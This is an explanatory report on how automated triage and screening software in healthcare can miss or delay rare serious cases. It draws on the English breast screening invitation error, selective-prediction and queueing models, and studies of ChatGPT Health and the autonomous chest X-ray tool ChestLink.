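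More recent designs differ in when they check the quality of the photograph. *Design and Validation of a Responsible Artificial Intelligence-based System* (2025) puts a separate quality model ahead of the models that grade disease, so that staff can repeat a bad photograph while the patient is still there. Each grade then leads to either a review in primary care after six or 12 months or a referral to a retina specialist. The system's summary of main actions includes no next step for a patient whose repeat photograph also fails, which can happen when a cataract clouds the view.

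*HierarchiRetina* (2026) describes a two-stage research system tested on 58,689 images. The system treats an ungradable image as a reason for referral, but it checks gradability only in the second stage. Any image that stops at the first stage is graded as a healthy eye, and no later step corrects a mistake. A blurred photograph could therefore come back as normal if the first stage mistook it for a healthy eye, whereas when the Thai system refused an image, the nurse at least knew that something was wrong.

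*Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) lists the Thai screening as an example of an "accountability vacuum", a gap in how people assign and carry out responsibilities, even where laws exist. The term fits the ungradable photographs reasonably well, because choosing a quality threshold and getting a patient to a specialist are different jobs. A stricter threshold means that someone else has to arrange more trips to a specialist.

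### Women who were never on the list

If software leaves a person out at the start, there is no request, order or deadline to go astray. On 2 May 2018, England's Health Secretary, Jeremy Hunt, told Parliament that an estimated 450,000 women aged 68 to 71 had not received their final invitations to breast screening, and he blamed a computer algorithm. Cancer Research UK's *450000 women missed out on breast screening appointments due to computer error* (2018) reported the official estimate that between 135 and 270 women had had their lives shortened.

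That December, the Independent Breast Screening Review (2018), which Hunt commissioned, found instead that most of these women had missed nothing under the rules that screening units had followed for decades. Units invite all the eligible women at a GP practice together every three years, based on their year of birth. A woman can therefore expect her last invitation in the calendar year she turns 68, 69 or 70, depending on when her practice's turn comes, so some women are still 67 at their last screening.

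In November 2013, officials wrote a new service specification, the document that sets out what the programme must deliver. Under it, women should have a screening within 36 months of the previous one "until they reach the age of 71". Read literally, this entitled a woman screened at 67 to one more screening. The Review found no ministerial decision behind this wording, and nobody had changed the software or told the screening units. None of the three national bodies involved could establish how the document had been signed off.

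The software did have a fault, but it affected few women. In 2009, a trial called AgeX began testing whether to extend screening to women aged 47 to 49 and 71 to 73. A program randomly added either the younger or the older group to each practice's list. It used the "batch selection date" that staff typed in to decide who was in each group. Suppose a woman was born on 15 December 1945 and her screening was due on 1 December 2015, when she was 69. Any version of the policy entitled her to an invitation. If staff entered a date in January 2016, because screening at her practice would run into the new year, the program subtracted 70 from 2016 and treated everyone born before 1946 as part of the older trial group. If it had added the younger group to her practice's list, it closed her case and she got no invitation. The company that maintained the software had questioned the use of this date in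 2009, but the official responsible for the product confirmed by email that it should stay.

The Review also found that, over nine years, units failed to invite about 5,000 women whom they should have invited under any reasonable reading of the rules. It attributed most of these cases to staff having to type each list's settings into two separate systems, and to delays. At any given time, at least one in five units was missing the three-year interval between invitations, so a woman due at 70 could turn 71 and drop off the list before her practice's turn came.

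| Number of women | When | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| 450,000 | May 2018 | The highest possible number, which included women who had moved or died |
| 195,565 | June 2018 | A revised figure from newer data |
| About 122,000 | Later in 2018 | A further revision, after more investigation |
| About 5,000 | December 2018 | Women the Review considered wrongly left out |

The National Audit Office (2019), which audits public spending, gives the June figure as 174,000. The bigger disagreement is between the last two rows. On the day the Review appeared, Public Health England's *Internal PHE investigation into the national breast screening incident of 2018* (2018) still described a system failure that had denied over 120,000 women a final screening. The agency, which supported the programme, measured the failure against the 2013 specification.

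The Review's objection is strongest for women whose last invitation fell due before the specification existed, about half of those it considered. The objection is weaker for later cases, because the specification was public and the Review accepted that one could argue it had created a reasonable expectation. But the letters women received said that anyone who would be 70 or over in three years' time would not automatically get another invitation, and more women probably read those letters than a contract document.

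*Report details failings behind U.K. breast screening debacle* (AuntMinnieEurope, 2018) reported that officials had also reduced their estimate of the maximum number of deaths, from 270 to 75. Both estimates predate the Review, so neither describes the 5,000 women alone. The Review gave no total of its own and recommended individual assessments for the women who had since developed breast cancer. The announcement also did some harm by frightening many women who had missed nothing.

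### Who could have noticed

| Case | Who could see the failure | Who had a duty to look | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging alerts in Houston | Either clinician, while the alert lasted | Both, under the researchers' definition, though some clinicians disagreed | Researchers compared alerts with patients' notes |
| Letters in Newcastle | The consultant whose folder held them | The second clinician for each letter, and the trust for all of them | Staff took concerns to the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services, and it wrote to the trust |
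| Ungradable photographs in Thailand | The nurse, until the patient left, and then the patient | The nurse for the referral, with nobody clearly responsible for the whole journey | Researchers watched and interviewed nurses |
| Breast screening invitations in England | Each unit for its own area, and national officials from 2016 | Each unit, through monthly failsafe reports, with no single owner nationally | Officials were checking whether some units had stopped inviting women under 50 |

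In Houston, both clinicians had the result in front of them, but being able to see a failure and having a duty to look were not enough. In Newcastle, the people who knew that the record system was causing trouble lacked the power to change it. Computing reported that consultants had complained for years that the system was slow and hard to use, though that is a broader complaint than a warning about unsent letters.

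Until 2016, English screening officials had no national view of the data, and their reports would not have shown that a small number of women in their late sixties and early seventies were missing. A new system then let them see that some 69-year-olds were dropping out. The fault was real, but officials misjudged its size because they did not understand how units had always chosen whom to invite. The trial's researchers and one of the agency's quality specialists explained this to them early on, but the agency instead followed legal advice based on the specification. The Review noted that the programme had no senior responsible owner who could have reconciled the two accounts.

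Hunt's announcement prompted Scotland's screening service, which ran on different software and had no part in the 2013 specification, to audit its own records. It found 1,762 women who had not received their final invitation because repeated delays had pushed their dates back over the years.

Hospitals can look for unsent letters much sooner than Newcastle did. HSSIB found that some now check by hand each day that a summary was sent for every patient discharged the day before. Elsewhere, the GP who never received the summary is often the first to notice. GPs told HSSIB that they did not always report a missing summary, because they had little time, could not find the right person to contact, or had reported earlier ones and seen nothing change.

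## Why can automation concentrate risk in a small number of cases?

An automated workflow changes where dangerous cases end up, even if it never loses one. If software clears the easy cases, clinicians get a shorter list of patients who are much sicker than average. Any serious case that the software clears by mistake joins a large group that nobody plans to review. If the software only reorders a list, the patients it ranks too low wait longer than they would have without it.

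### Letting software decline to decide

Selective prediction means that a model decides only when it is confident enough, and passes everything else on. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe it with two functions. The first, f, gives an answer for a case x. The second, g, equals 1 if the model should answer and 0 if it should abstain. Coverage, written φ, is the share of cases that the model answers:

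φ = E[g(x)]

E stands for the average over all cases. Selective risk, R, is the average error among the cases the model does answer:

R = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / φ

Here y is the true answer and ℓ is the loss, which in the simplest version is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The deferral threshold, θ, is the confidence a model must reach before it answers. If κ(x) is its confidence score, then:

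g(x) = 1 if κ(x) ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise

Raising the threshold θ sends more cases to people. It should also reduce the error among the cases that remain automated, provided that the score tends to be low where the model is wrong. Geifman and El-Yaniv accept that no real score will rank every case correctly.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of everyday things, one network labelled about 93.5% of the test pictures correctly when it had to label them all. When it could leave pictures unanswered to meet a target of 1% error, it answered 78.6% of them and got 0.92% of those wrong. The unanswered pictures were as difficult as before, and someone else would have to label them. The figures imply that the network would have got roughly 27% of these pictures wrong.

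Choosing θ means deciding how bad an error is compared with a deferral. Under Chow's rule, which *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) restates, a classifier gives its most probable answer only when it is confident enough. If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a deferral carries a fixed penalty of c, the classifier should answer when its confidence is at least 1 − c. With c at 0.02, that means 98%. But if a disease affects 2% of patients, anyone can be 98% confident that a given patient doesn't have it without examining them. A clinical threshold therefore has to be based on a much larger penalty for missing a serious case than for an unnecessary review.

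Geifman and El-Yaniv think such costs are often hard to specify. Their method instead lets the user set a maximum error rate, then finds a threshold that should meet it with a chosen probability. This is easier to use, but the guarantee covers the average case. The version they tested would count sending a healthy patient for review and sending a sick one home as the same error.

### Learning whom to ask

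Selective prediction takes no account of whether the person who receives a case will do any better with it. In learning to defer, training also settles who should decide. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train the software to reduce the errors of the whole system, its own plus the expert's:

L = E[1(h(x) ≠ y) · 1(r(x) = 0) + 1(m ≠ y) · 1(r(x) = 1)]

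In this formula h(x) is the model's answer and m is the expert's. The function r(x) is 0 if the model decides and 1 if the expert does, and 1(…) equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true. The best possible rule is to defer a case whenever:

highest P(y | x) ≤ P(m = y | x)

The decision depends on whether the probability the model gives to its best answer is higher than a clinician's chance of being right about a similar case. If the model is 90% sure and clinicians get 95% of similar cases right, a clinician should decide. If the model is only 70% sure but clinicians get 60% of such cases right, the software keeps the case, so a doubtful case does not always go to a person.

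| Method | What it assumes about the human reader |
|---|---|
| Selective classification | Nothing, because no reader appears in the calculation |
| Reject option with a fixed cost | Deferring costs the same for every case, whoever reads it |
| Learning to defer | A sample of the expert's past decisions is a fair guide to future ones |

The assumption behind learning to defer is the most realistic of these, but deployment can undermine it. A hospital would probably collect the sample while clinicians were still reading every case. After deployment they would see mostly difficult cases, which may change how they decide. Mozannar and Sontag tested the method on chest X-rays with synthetic experts, so their experiment can't show how real radiologists would respond. Newer work, such as *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), no longer relies on one fixed expert. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer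 with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a 2025 paper on controlling how much of the work goes to each expert.

### Ten thousand invented cases

In an invented example, a service receives 10,000 cases, of which 200 are serious. Its software closes 8,000 without a clinician's review and sends the other 2,000 to clinicians. Twelve of the closed cases are serious.

| Group | Cases | Serious cases | Share that is serious |
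|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |
| Auto-cleared | 8,000 | 12 | 0.15% |
| Sent to clinicians | 2,000 | 188 | 9.4% |

Coverage is 80% and selective risk is 0.15%, so the supplier could truthfully advertise that 99.85% of clearances are correct. But the 12 patients wrongly cleared, out of 8,000 clearances, are 6% of the 200 patients who are seriously ill. Because serious illness is rare in this group, a program that cleared 8,000 cases at random would still be correct about 98% of the time, while clearing about 160 of the seriously ill.

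Suppose clinicians reading all 10,000 cases would miss 5% of the serious ones, or 10 patients. The software misses 12 among the 8,000 cases it doesn't defer, so the total would be higher than 10 even if clinicians reviewed the 2,000 deferred cases perfectly.

Real review is not perfect, so the total may be higher, depending on whether the software and the clinicians tend to miss the same people. The total stays at 12 if the clinicians' 10 misses are all among the 12 that the software cleared, and rises to 22 if there is no overlap. A supplier's accuracy figure does not measure this overlap. To measure it, a service would need the software's and the clinicians' decisions on the same patients.

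The 12 serious cases are also hard to find afterwards. If staff check 100 cleared cases at random, there is about an 86% chance that none is serious. They would need to check about 1,770 to have a 95% chance of including at least one, and they would still have to recognise it as serious.

### Which patients the software misses

The 12 missed cases are unlikely to be a random selection. Suppose, in the same invented example, that 20 of the 200 seriously ill patients have an unusual form of the disease, and that 8 of the 12 missed cases are in this group. The software has then missed 40% of the unusual cases and about 2% of the others, while its overall miss rate is still 6%.

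Hidden stratification occurs when a category contains unlabelled subgroups and a model does much worse on some of them. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes an example from a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. The model was built to detect pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray, and 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set showed one.

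The researchers measured performance by AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with the condition than to one without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The model scored 0.87 overall, 0.94 on patients with a drain and 0.77 on patients without one. It had apparently learned partly to recognise the drain, which is the treatment. The overall score mostly describes patients whom doctors had already treated, but the patients without a drain are the ones in danger, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

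The same paper examined a model that found 98.1% of hip fractures overall but 90.0% of the subtle ones. Subtle fractures made up 6% of the total (38 of 643) but, on these figures, about a third of those the model missed. The exact rate for subtle fractures is uncertain because it comes from 38 images, though the difference was statistically significant.

Somebody has to think of a subgroup before they can measure it. A radiologist can label likely subgroups in advance or look through a model's mistakes for a pattern, which is how the team noticed the drains. The team also tried grouping similar images automatically. This worked fairly well in the pneumothorax data, where 17% of the images in the group with many errors showed drains, against 84% in the group with few errors. It did not separate the subgroups usefully in a set of bone and joint X-rays. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) adds that clinically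 relevant failures do not always correspond to the information developers have. A supplier could therefore report accuracy by age and sex and still miss the subgroup where the model performs poorly.

A stricter confidence threshold may not protect the group for which a model is least accurate. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that letting a model abstain when its confidence is low can widen the accuracy gap between groups even as average accuracy improves. This can happen when the model makes high-confidence errors on one group. Raising the threshold then removes the low-confidence answers for that group, many of which were right, and leaves the high-confidence errors.

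### Confidence in unfamiliar cases

Predictive models return an answer even for patients unlike anyone in their training data, and that answer can come with high confidence. Many classifiers score each possible answer so that the scores add up to 1, and Geifman and El-Yaniv used the highest score as their measure of confidence. If an unfamiliar image shares a strong feature with a familiar category, its highest score can be close to 1.

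The error guarantee doesn't cover this situation either. It applies only to new cases from the same population as the sample used to set the threshold. A new scanner, a different mix of patients or a new disease can break that condition, but the software will keep clearing cases at the old threshold.

Some hospitals could add a second program that looks for unfamiliar images. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) reports that such detectors are good at catching clearly unusual images. They are less reliable at catching small differences in how staff took the image, which can make a model less accurate without the detector flagging the image.

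Sometimes an unusual case does visibly stop the process, as the ungradable eye photographs did in Thailand. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, a prospective study of chest X-rays, automated data handling failed for images taken from nonstandard angles, such as the side.

### Waiting behind the flagged cases

Much of the triage software in radiology moves suspicious scans to the front of the list, but radiologists still read every scan, so the risk for patients whose scans are not flagged is delay. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) use queueing theory to calculate this delay in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*. They work for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had cleared more than 87 such devices by the time they wrote.

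Take one radiologist who always finishes the current scan before starting another. Their formula for two priority classes then comes down to:

W₊ = W₀ / (1 − ρ₊)

W₋ = W₀ / [(1 − ρ₊)(1 − ρ)]

W₊ is the average wait for a flagged scan and W₋ for an unflagged one. The total load, ρ, is the share of the radiologist's time that all scans take up, and ρ₊ is the share that flagged scans take up. W₀ is the average time a newly arrived scan waits for the radiologist to finish the one in progress. A flagged scan waits for the scan in progress and any flagged scans already in the list. An unflagged scan waits for everything ahead of it and for flagged scans that arrive later and jump the queue, so its formula has a second term in the denominator.

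Suppose, again with invented numbers, that reading times follow an exponential distribution (many short reads and a few long ones) with a mean of 10 minutes. For that distribution W₀ is simply ρ times the mean reading time. With a total load of 90%, W₀ is 9 minutes. If the radiologist reads scans in order of arrival, the average wait is 9 / (1 − 0.9), or 90 minutes. If flagged scans take up 20% of the radiologist's time, the waits become:

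- Flagged: 9 / 0.8 = 11.25 minutes
- Unflagged: 9 / (0.8 × 0.1) = 112.5 minutes

The average wait across all patients is still 90 minutes because the software hasn't made anyone read faster. Each flagged patient waits nearly 79 minutes less, while each unflagged patient waits 22.5 minutes longer, and there are three and a half times as many unflagged patients.

For most unflagged patients the loss doesn't matter, since they are well. It matters for a sick patient whom the software failed to flag. An earlier FDA model, from Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, gives the average wait for people who have the disease as:

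W(diseased) = sensitivity × W₊ + (1 − sensitivity) × W₋

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the software flags. At 94%, the figure in the 10,000-case example, these patients' average wait falls from 90 minutes to about 17. A hospital that looked only at this average would miss that 6% of them would wait longer than before. The 2023 model differs only in assuming that the radiologist drops the current scan as soon as a flagged one arrives. With the same invented loads, interruption would widen the gap in waits, to 2.5 minutes for flagged scans and 115 minutes for the rest.

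Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, simulated this with data from a university hospital in Hamburg. They timed 1,408 real examinations, then simulated about a million X-rays to compare several ways of ordering the list. The table gives turnaround times, which include both waiting and reading, for patients with a pneumothorax.

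| How the list was ordered | Average (minutes) | Longest (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 80.1 | 890 |
| Software, set for few false alarms | 35.6 | 1,178 |
| Software, set to miss few cases | 36.7 | 1,293 |
| Few false alarms, plus a maximum wait | 38.5 | 979 |
| A perfect classifier | 30.3 | 320 |

The software more than halved the average turnaround but lengthened the longest one, because scans it had wrongly called normal went to the end of the list. Setting it to miss fewer cases didn't help. A likely reason is that this setting also produced many more false alarms, which put more people ahead of the few patients it still missed. A maximum wait, after which any scan moves to the front, added about three minutes to the average turnaround and cut the longest by more than three hours. Each longest turnaround comes from one simulated patient, so small differences between them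 mean little, but the gap between 320 minutes and the rest is large enough to suggest that missed cases caused most of the problem.

Even software that never missed its target could delay other emergencies. Mastrianni and colleagues modelled brain scans from patients with a blocked artery or bleeding around the brain. When a device looked only for blocked arteries, the more time it saved those patients, the longer patients with bleeding waited. In another scenario, devices covered the blockage and one kind of bleed but not a second kind. Most patients with the second kind would fall into the lowest priority class, and the rest would avoid it only because a device mistakenly flagged them for another condition. These results come from calculations and simulations with a single radiologist, a setting the researchers chose to show the largest likely effects.

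### When concentration does no harm, or helps

Triage is meant to put serious cases in front of clinicians, so a queue in which 9.4% of patients are seriously ill is not a fault in itself. Whether patients benefit depends on how many serious cases the software clears and on what clinicians do with the time they save. If the software in the invented example cleared 4 serious cases instead of 12, clinicians could miss 6 of the other 196 and still match the original total of 10 missed cases. Their miss rate would have to fall from 5% to about 3%. They may well achieve this if they keep the extra time, because they would be reading a fifth as many cases. If managers use the saving to cut staff, there is no reason to expect the miss rate to improve, and at 5% the total would be about 14.

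Concentration can also send each case to whoever handles it better. Mozannar and Sontag give an artificial example with two groups, in which an expert is perfect on the larger group and a simple model does badly on both if it is trained on everyone. If the model leaves the larger group to the expert, it can specialise in the smaller one, and the two together do better than either would alone. For this to work in a clinic, someone would have to know which patients the experts find difficult, and the experts' abilities would have to stay the same.

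Not every model has a weak group. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* found that abstaining can work well when a model is equally accurate for all groups before it abstains. Poor performance on some groups is also fairly harmless. In the bone and joint X-rays, the model did poorly on degenerative joint disease, but Oakden-Rayner and colleagues thought this unlikely to matter clinically because the disease is rarely a surprise and rarely causes rapid complications.

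Delay depends heavily on how busy the service is. Suppose the radiologist in the queueing example were busy 50% of the time instead of 90%, with the same proportion of scans flagged. The average wait would be 10 minutes if scans were read in order of arrival. If flagged scans were read first, the average would be about 6 minutes for those scans and 11 for the others, so a patient whose scan was wrongly left unflagged would wait little more than a minute longer.

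Data from a US academic medical centre fit this pattern. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) examined 11,252 scans for suspected blood clots in the lungs, taken before and after the centre introduced triage software. For patients who had a clot, the average time to a first report during working hours fell from 68.9 minutes to 46.7. On nights, weekends and holidays, when scans arrived less often, it went from 44.8 to 42.0, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison was not randomised, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed. It also covered only patients with a clot, and didn't measure how much longer other patients waited.

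## What do studies of triage tools show about rare and difficult cases?

Studies of triage software range from tests of a chatbot on invented patients to a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women. Nearly all of them include few severe or unusual cases, and few followed up the patients whom the software cleared.

### Four emergencies in ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026, and researchers in New York began testing it two days later. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) used 60 vignettes, short descriptions of invented patients. Each of 30 cases appeared once with symptoms and history alone and once with findings such as blood tests added. The team varied the patient's race and sex, whether the message mentioned an obstacle to getting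 care, and whether it included a misleading remark, such as a friend saying the symptoms were nothing serious. That made 16 versions of each vignette and 960 responses.

Three doctors used published guidelines to set the correct urgency for each vignette. Half the vignettes had a single right answer. Among these, ChatGPT Health did worst on the mildest and the most severe cases.

| Correct advice | Vignettes | Responses | Share correct |
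|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

The errors in the top row were all over-triage, mostly advice to book an ordinary appointment, while those in the bottom row were all under-triage. In 33 of 64 responses to emergency cases (51.6%), ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

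Those 64 responses covered only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one response, ChatGPT Health described the asthma patient's slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing, then played it down, partly because he could still speak in full sentences. ChatGPT Health sent the DKA patient to the emergency department every time when it had only his symptoms, but under-triaged him in 5 of 16 responses when it also had his blood results. In four of those five, the patient was described as Black. The study found no significant effect of race overall, but its sample was too small to rule one out.

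Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and ChatGPT Health under-triaged none of them in 128 responses. In vignettes where the doctors accepted either of two adjacent triage levels, only 3 of 480 responses fell below the lower one. The researchers suggest that the software recognises classic emergencies but fails when the urgency depends on how an illness is progressing.

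ChatGPT Health can escalate by showing a banner that links to a US crisis line, but it did so inconsistently. The banner appeared for only 4 of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. One 27-year-old patient had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only his symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood results, which have no bearing on the risk of suicide.

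### How much of the error came from the test?

The 51.6% figure spread widely and was sometimes misreported. Pulse's *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds* incorrectly said in one passage that the tool had under-triaged more than half of all cases. The figure applies only to the 64 emergency responses.

Even for emergencies, the error rate depends heavily on which ones the researchers chose. In the published *Peer Review File* (2026), one reviewer pointed out that the main test covered only two emergency conditions and that the model looked better once the textbook cases were included. With those cases added, it made 33 errors in 192 responses, or 17%. The same reviewer argued that 960 responses overstated the size of the test, because most of the variations hardly changed the advice. Another reviewer objected that nobody had checked the vignettes against the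 messages real users send. The researchers replied that real messages are less complete, so real performance was unlikely to be better, which is plausible but can't be confirmed from their data.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, challenged the original prompt, which required a single letter from A to D, limited the model to the information in the message, and did not allow clarifying questions. They gave the original vignettes and prompt to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The table shows how often models under-triaged each emergency.

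| Vignette | ChatGPT Health | Six other models |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 |
| Asthma, with test results | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 |
| DKA, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 |
| DKA, with test results | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 |

The six models under-triaged in 17% of these responses. When the researchers rewrote the vignettes in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, the rate rose to 50%. When they kept the patient's words but asked for a single-letter answer, the rate was 21%.

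Most of the rise in under-triage came from how the answers were scored. All the free-text answers counted as under-triage had been labelled "24 to 48 hours", although they typically advised the patient to be seen the same day. For the DKA patient with no test results, the models said to check his glucose and ketones immediately, and to go to the emergency department if they were high or he couldn't check. Two language models acting as judges had to assign this conditional advice a single letter for urgency, and they often chose the less urgent option.

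The effect can also be the opposite. In a separate set of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care for an asthma attack in all 25 free-text answers and in none of the 25 answers limited to a single letter. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had concluded in an earlier version of the paper that natural conversation corrects triage errors, but they dropped that claim after the fuller test.

This is a strong objection to treating 51.6% as the rate at which ChatGPT Health fails real patients, but it doesn't show that the product is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, which ran on a different model, gpt-5-mini. They also used only one of the 16 versions of each vignette, and on those versions ChatGPT Health under-triaged one emergency in four. The case of the asthma patient with no test results scored poorly in every format. Whether those answers were wrong is a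 matter of medical opinion, because the doctor who audited them did not share the original team's view that the patient needed the emergency department at once.

Conditional advice, such as "Go in if your ketones are high," can be medically reasonable, but it leaves the patient to do the test, understand the result and act on it. If he falls asleep instead, nobody else knows that he has a problem.

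### Newer models, other cases

OpenAI told Pulse that the study did not reflect typical use and that the company continually updates the model. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant was better at recognising when someone may need urgent care. Doctors on OpenAI's panel found that the model missed warning signs less often than older models did, and less often than doctors who wrote their own answers with unlimited time. OpenAI ran this comparison on its own product.

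Results from independent studies vary with the cases tested. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* is a benchmark of questions about breathing problems that included 50 high-risk responses from each of three models. It reports under-triage in 4 of the 50 responses from ChatGPT-5.5, 8 from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 from Grok 4.1.

*Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice Using Prompts* found mostly the opposite error. Over-triage accounted for 88% of the mistakes, and with the default prompt the models recognised both emergency cases every time. Prompts that imitated human reasoning raised the share of self-care cases that the models got right from 13% to between 25% and 30%, but they also led the models to miss emergencies in 1% to 2% of trials. A health service faces the same trade-off whenever it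 adjusts a tool to send fewer well people to a doctor, though a study with two emergency cases can't show how it would work for other illnesses.

In July 2026, OpenAI began letting US users connect their medical records, according to *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). In Ramaswamy and colleagues' test, more information raised ChatGPT Health's overall accuracy from 55% to 78%, but the patients it wrongly reassured about DKA were exactly those whose blood results it had.

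### Online triage with real patients

Studies of patients are needed to show whether a triage tool causes harm, because vignettes can only show whether its advice is bad. Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026) looked for such studies in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*. They searched for prospective studies of triage software that real patients had used and found four, all of rule-based tools.

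| Country | What researchers compared the tool with | Patients compared | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | A nurse's assessment | 877 | 151 (17.2%) |
| Canada | A doctor's assessment | 581 | 9 (2%) |
| Netherlands | A nurse's assessment by phone | 126 | 14 (11%) |
| United States | Emergency visits within 48 hours | 16 who made a visit | 2 (12.5%) |

These percentages measure different things. The Canadian team counted only missed urgent cases that could have caused harm. The Finnish team classed most under-triage errors as safe, so it reported that 97.6% of assessments were safe even though the tool had under-triaged 17.2%. The team also reviewed the 21 most worrying assessments individually and found no patient whose safety had suffered, which offers limited reassurance.

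The studies included very few severely ill patients. The Canadian tool identified all ten emergencies among its 581 patients, 281 of whom were in hospital emergency departments rather than primary care, but a tool that misses three in ten emergencies would still have a small chance of identifying all ten. The Dutch study compared the app with a nurse for only 126 of 4,456 respondents, so it provides little evidence about the rest. None of the four studies assessed adverse events or followed patients long term. Alamoudi and colleagues pooled three of the studies and estimated safe triage at 91%, with a 95% confidence interval from 32% to 99.5%.

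In England, patients sent 8.3 million online consultation requests in October 2025, up from 2.7 million two years earlier. If software dangerously under-triaged one request in 10,000, that would be 830 requests a month at the October volume, but a study of 877 patients would probably include none.

None of the four studies took place in the UK. The review excluded retrospective studies and vignettes, so it left out other kinds of evidence on NHS tools, such as *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, which compared the NHS 111 online symptom checker with ChatGPT and Gemini. Both chatbots sent the patients in all five emergency vignettes to the emergency department. The NHS tool sent four of them and offered the fifth a call with a nurse. That patient had acute angle-closure glaucoma, a sudden rise in eye pressure that can cause blindness. A nurse might well have caught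 it if the call came quickly. The NHS tool triaged all the non-emergency cases correctly, while both chatbots over-triaged a kidney infection. Five emergencies are too few to rank the three tools.

RAND Europe and the University of Oxford are conducting a broader evaluation through DECIDE, their research centre for technology-enabled care. The evaluation, which has not yet reported results, will cover how NHS services use AI triage at first contact, how they monitor it, and whether it works equally well for different groups of patients. It will also cover how such triage could fit into the NHS App, where the government plans an AI feature for non-urgent enquiries by 2028.

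Human staff also make triage errors. *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* (Basu, 2026) describes an audit of 5.3 million visits to 21 US emergency departments, where staff sorted patients on a five-level scale and under-triaged 3.3% of visits. This rate isn't comparable to ChatGPT Health's 51.6%, because it covers all visits and the 51.6% covers only emergencies. A closer comparison is the rate among patients who needed life-saving treatment, about a third of whom staff failed to put in the most urgent group. Those patients were already in a hospital, though, where someone could notice them getting worse.

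### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, is designed to report a chest X-ray without a radiologist when it rates the image as normal with high confidence. Radiologists read all the others. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* makes a reasonable case for this. It cites estimates that only 1% to 20% of chest X-rays show disease, and argues that reading so many normal ones may make radiologists more likely to miss an abnormality.

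AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes the largest test here, a British comparison of ChestLink's output with clinicians' reports on 82,761 X-rays. The clinicians had already reported every image, so no patient's care depended on the software. The software classed 9,821 X-rays as normal. Clinicians had reported something abnormal in 426 of these, and the researchers judged 15 of the 426 clinically significant.

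The article gives the 9,821 as 26.5% of the X-rays that clinicians considered normal. They are about 12% of the whole list, which is a better guide to the work a hospital might save. It is also unclear whether the 426 disputed X-rays are among the 9,821 or additional to them, but the error rate is about 0.15% either way. As in the invented 10,000-case example, that rate doesn't measure the share of all seriously abnormal X-rays that the software would have cleared.

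Some of the 426 may not be the software's mistakes, because the clinicians could be wrong, and so could the language-processing tool that sorted their reports into normal and abnormal. The comparison also can't detect errors that the clinician and the software share. If both missed a small cancer, the case counted as a success, and only following the patient would reveal the error.

Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* describes a Danish study that compared both ChestLink and radiologists' reports with a separate standard. Of the 1,529 patients, 1,100 had abnormal X-rays. ChestLink detected 99.1% of the abnormal images, nearly 27 percentage points more than the radiologists' reports did. Some of that gap may reflect findings that radiologists saw but didn't think worth mentioning. Even so, software that flags more abnormal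 images than routine reports do could plausibly prevent harm as well as cause it.

With such high sensitivity, ChestLink could clear only 28% of the normal X-rays, according to *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows* (Morton, 2023). That is about 120 images. It also missed some ten abnormal images, so roughly one in 13 of the X-rays it cleared would have been abnormal. The proportion would be far lower in a clinic where most patients are well.

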